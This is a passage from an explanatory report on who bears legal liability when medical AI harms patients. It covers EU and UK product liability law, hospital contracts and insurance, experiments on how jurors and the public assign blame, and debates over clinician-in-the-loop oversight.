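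The developer may be liable for a defective product if the software had a flawed design or came with inadequate warnings, though US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review route, protects a manufacturer from many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market by a less strict route, based on similarity to an existing device, which usually doesn't give this protection.

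*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests that the developer is liable when an autonomous tool fails despite being used correctly, and that the clinician is liable when the tool only assists. This rule doesn't work well when a developer's update introduces a defect into software that assists a radiologist, because a court could reasonably hold both the developer and the radiologist liable.

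### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the developer's. A patient seeking compensation from the developer must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts will presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

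Developers remain liable for defects they introduce through updates, so the directive would help the woman whose bleed the updated software missed. If the software had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had ignored it, she would have to rely on national negligence law instead. A hospital that substantially modifies a system without the developer's involvement, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, could itself count as the manufacturer.

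The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Many summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the date as December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. The previous directive still covers older products, as the National Law Review notes, so hospitals are likely to use some software under each set of rules for some years.

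Patients in England and Wales may find it harder to get compensation for injuries caused by defective software. Medical Protection, an organization that defends doctors, cites a court ruling that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The law firm Marks & Clerk says the question isn't entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review product liability. If the ruling stands, an injured patient would have to prove that someone was negligent, and the clinician may be the easiest person to sue.

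### Contracts and insurance

The contract between a hospital and a developer can determine who bears the cost of an injury. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million to a patient injured because of a faulty software update. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital bears the other $1.85 million. An indemnity clause can shift more of the risk to the hospital by requiring it to reimburse the developer for claims that arise from clinical use. The contract may also state that the software only supports a clinician's judgment, which helps the developer argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

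*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises buyers to review warranties, liability limits and indemnities, and to record any risks they leave unresolved. It also warns that a contract does not override a clinician's legal duties. Under the EU directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but the developer and the hospital can still agree between themselves who will bear the loss.

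*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* proposes a contract that makes the clinician responsible for everyday use and the vendor responsible for demonstrated defects in the design or an update. A no-fault fund would compensate patients in the remaining cases. This arrangement is weak because the clinician stays responsible until someone proves a defect, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A hospital that signs such a contract should demand access to version histories, test results and logs.

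Insurance is harder to arrange when software acts alone. Malpractice insurance covers a doctor's own professional mistakes, so it may not pay for a prescription that no doctor reviewed. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures, and must accept it and carry appropriate insurance. This arrangement would suit a service like Utah's, where doctors would eventually review only 5–10% of prescription renewals.

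An insurer would also have to allow for many claims from a single cause. If a software fault seriously harmed 0.1% of a service's 100,000 patients, 100 people could claim at once. At $200,000 each, their claims would total $20 million, four times the limit of a $5 million policy. A regulator that lets software prescribe should therefore ask how much the policy would pay for one widespread fault, as well as for one injured patient.

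Clinicians think organizations should carry much of the responsibility for autonomous prescribing. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US prescribers to rate the responsibility of five parties after an AI prescription caused a serious drug reaction. In all four versions of the case, respondents gave the developer, the regulator and the health system a higher average rating than they gave the clinician and the patient. But the patient always had the lowest rating, which pulled down that second average, so the results do not show that respondents held clinicians less responsible than organizations in every version.

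When the AI had passed the case to a clinician who agreed with it, respondents gave the clinician slightly more responsibility if the AI had reported low confidence than if it had reported high confidence, a difference of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system. Some wrote that they would refuse to use AI if they were liable for its mistakes.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

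US juries often decide whether a doctor's care was reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults judged radiologists in invented lawsuits. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
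|---|---|
| The radiologist had not used AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, participants judged a radiologist who made the same mistake each time. They were much harsher when the AI had been right, and more lenient when they were given information about the AI's errors. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. If so, a hospital's own records of the AI's false alarms and missed cases could matter in court.

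Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same research group asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the warning.

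A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, but it would lose some of the time that AI might save. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, worries about radiologists who agree with AI to protect themselves. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. A radiologist who already tends to trust the software would also have a legal reason to defer to it.

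Lawyers have also worried that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following good but unusual AI advice. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors predicted this because courts usually protect doctors who follow standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases.

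The participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after a doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

| Group | Dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
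|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US laypeople | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German laypeople | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

US laypeople rated either dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German physicians also rated the nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no clear difference to how they rated the standard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated the doctor about equally reasonable for following the advice or rejecting it. This is good evidence against Price's prediction about how people judge doctors, although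 real juries also hear expert witnesses and follow a judge's instructions. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally think any of the decisions clearly unreasonable.

### How the public blames hospitals

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, studied how people judged the hospital rather than the doctor. In their first study, 299 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, considered a harmful event that involved a physician, AI or both. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 for the physician alone, 5.10 for the physician with AI and 5.80 for AI alone. They were also more likely to say they would complain or take legal action when AI was involved.

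The second study had 602 participants and compared three ways for physicians and AI to work together. Higher numbers mean stronger reactions:

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Physician and AI, "autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Physician and AI, "sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
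| Physician and AI, "interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration, where the physician actively worked with the AI, clearly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reported that this collaboration reduced negative reactions in general, and had listed legal action as one of those reactions. The evidence on legal action is weaker, because the drop from 4.62 to 4.09 could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

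These ratings measure what people said they would do after reading an invented case. They suggest that a doctor's presence does little to reassure the public unless the doctor seems to take an active part. A hospital could respond by giving doctors more time to review AI output, or by making the review more visible without improving it. The second approach might reduce complaints but would not prevent injuries.

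### Why a clinician might carry final responsibility

Professional bodies want physicians to keep the final decision because physicians know things about the patient that the software doesn't, and because patients need someone who can answer for their care. A licensing board can question a doctor and suspend their license, but has no comparable power over most software. The American College of Physicians and the American Medical Association have both objected to clinical decisions by AI without adequate physician oversight, and many patients seem to agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

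Giving the clinician final responsibility also fits existing rules. According to a legal columnist in Physician's Weekly, doctors who sign an AI-drafted note are fully liable for its contents, as they would be for a human scribe's note. Japan's health ministry took a similar position in 2018, when it described AI as a tool and gave the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that the ministry probably wanted to keep the familiar rules while the technology was new, and questions whether "tool" still describes software that has more influence on diagnosis.

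The American Medical Association wants physicians to oversee autonomous AI systems, but wants developers to accept liability when those systems fail. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) describes the alternative, in which a clinician absorbs the blame for a system they didn't design and can't control. Toro-Tobon and colleagues likewise argue that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

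### Price's case against relying on the clinician

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice." Regulators examine some systems before sale and hospitals test some locally, but both leave much of the checking to the clinician who sees the output. Price thinks most clinicians have neither the knowledge nor the time to do it.

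The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes software that learned to detect pneumonia on X-rays. It worked at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly have discovered this. Doctors may also lack basic facts about a system's training data. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information about patients' race.

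Price adds that a suitable expert may not be available. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he describes a hypothetical tool that can do some of an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer, so it would not help a town without one. For now, he wants hospitals to provide training and monitoring, and to define exactly what the clinician should do, such as checking the result's accuracy or explaining it kindly to the patient. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems for use with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples afterwards.

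No trial has yet shown that training protects doctors from wrong advice, which weakens one argument for clinician responsibility, that training will fill the gap in knowledge. Price accepts that medical schools will improve but expects automation bias to remain. A stronger argument is that even a well-tested system may lack the information that a patient has stopped taking a drug or was too confused to answer properly. The random audits that Price proposes would miss most of the resulting errors.

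Price is therefore most convincing about faults in the system itself, which are hard for a clinician treating one patient to find, and less convincing about facts that only someone with the patient can learn. Hospitals could hold clinicians responsible for learning those facts and for their own decisions, without making them guarantee that the software works. His longer-term plan also needs stronger evidence than most developers now have, because a trial in which doctors supervise the AI can't show how safe it would be without them.

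### The *Lancet* argument about institutions

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that human review mainly gives "symbolic reassurance" and that current rules make individuals responsible while hiding the part institutions play (summary and some extracts reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, and one supposedly neutral reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. In many poorer countries, where clinicians care for very large numbers of patients, they think a rule that assumes someone is always available to review AI could increase the risk.

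The bias in the care-management algorithm that predicted health spending became clear only when researchers compared thousands of patients. The people who chose spending as the target and those who bought the system had far more power to prevent that harm than the doctors who reviewed individual scores.

Hospitals often pay for their doctors' negligence, but the patient must first prove that a clinician was negligent. The trial then concentrates on what a radiologist overlooked, even if the hospital had bought untested software and doubled her workload. A claim for the hospital's own negligence would require the court to examine those decisions.

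Abulibdeh and colleagues propose greater liability for the organizations that design and deploy AI, community-owned bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and clinical discussions in which AI output is only one of several inputs. The liability proposal is the most persuasive, since it would make the parties that can prevent an error in many patients at once pay for it. But it could also make small hospitals avoid useful systems if they can't afford the insurance. Community bodies might notice harms that a hospital overlooks, but they would need technical help and a way to act quickly. Overworked staff, whose lack of time Abulibdeh and colleagues describe, would find longer clinical discussions difficult.

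In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) proposes a compromise in which the clinician remains the legally accountable decision-maker but institutions must validate the AI, because good average results can hide systematic harm to minority groups. She also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose evidence under its control. A developer that deleted the logs from a faulty update could then find it harder to blame a radiologist.

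### What a rushed clinic would have to change

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, from a collaboration between Duke Health and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC, argue that a clinician's judgment can protect patients only if the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says hospitals should provide for these conditions from the time they buy a system until they withdraw it.

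Consider a clinic where one doctor sees 30 patients a day in 12-minute appointments, and AI drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan for each patient. The doctor has to approve every plan before the patient leaves. The clinic could apply the four conditions as follows:

- **Knowledge.** The doctor has never learned that the developer tested the system only on adults, although the clinic treats children. The clinic should provide a short list of unsuitable patients and known faults, and update it when the software changes.
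- **Time.** If a proper check takes two minutes, 30 checks take an hour, or five appointments. The clinic could see 25 patients instead. It could also limit full checks to plans with a new drug, a changed dose or a possible emergency. If there are six of these a day, the checks would take 12 minutes, or one appointment.
- **Authority.** The doctor can accept a plan with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, and a manager questions doctors who reject many. The clinic should make both choices equally easy and judge doctors by whether they were right.
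- **Ability to intervene.** The software sends prescriptions to the pharmacy as soon as the doctor closes the record. The doctor needs a way to stop or recall one, order another test and reach a colleague, as well as a way to work safely when the system is off.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews an output, when they review it and how they document it. A clinic's record should include how much time the doctor had and what information the software displayed. After an injury, an investigator could use that record to distinguish a doctor who ignored a clear warning from one who had 20 seconds to approve a plan for a child. If a clinic can't spare even one appointment a day for checking, its managers have chosen to limit review and should answer for that choice along with the doctor.
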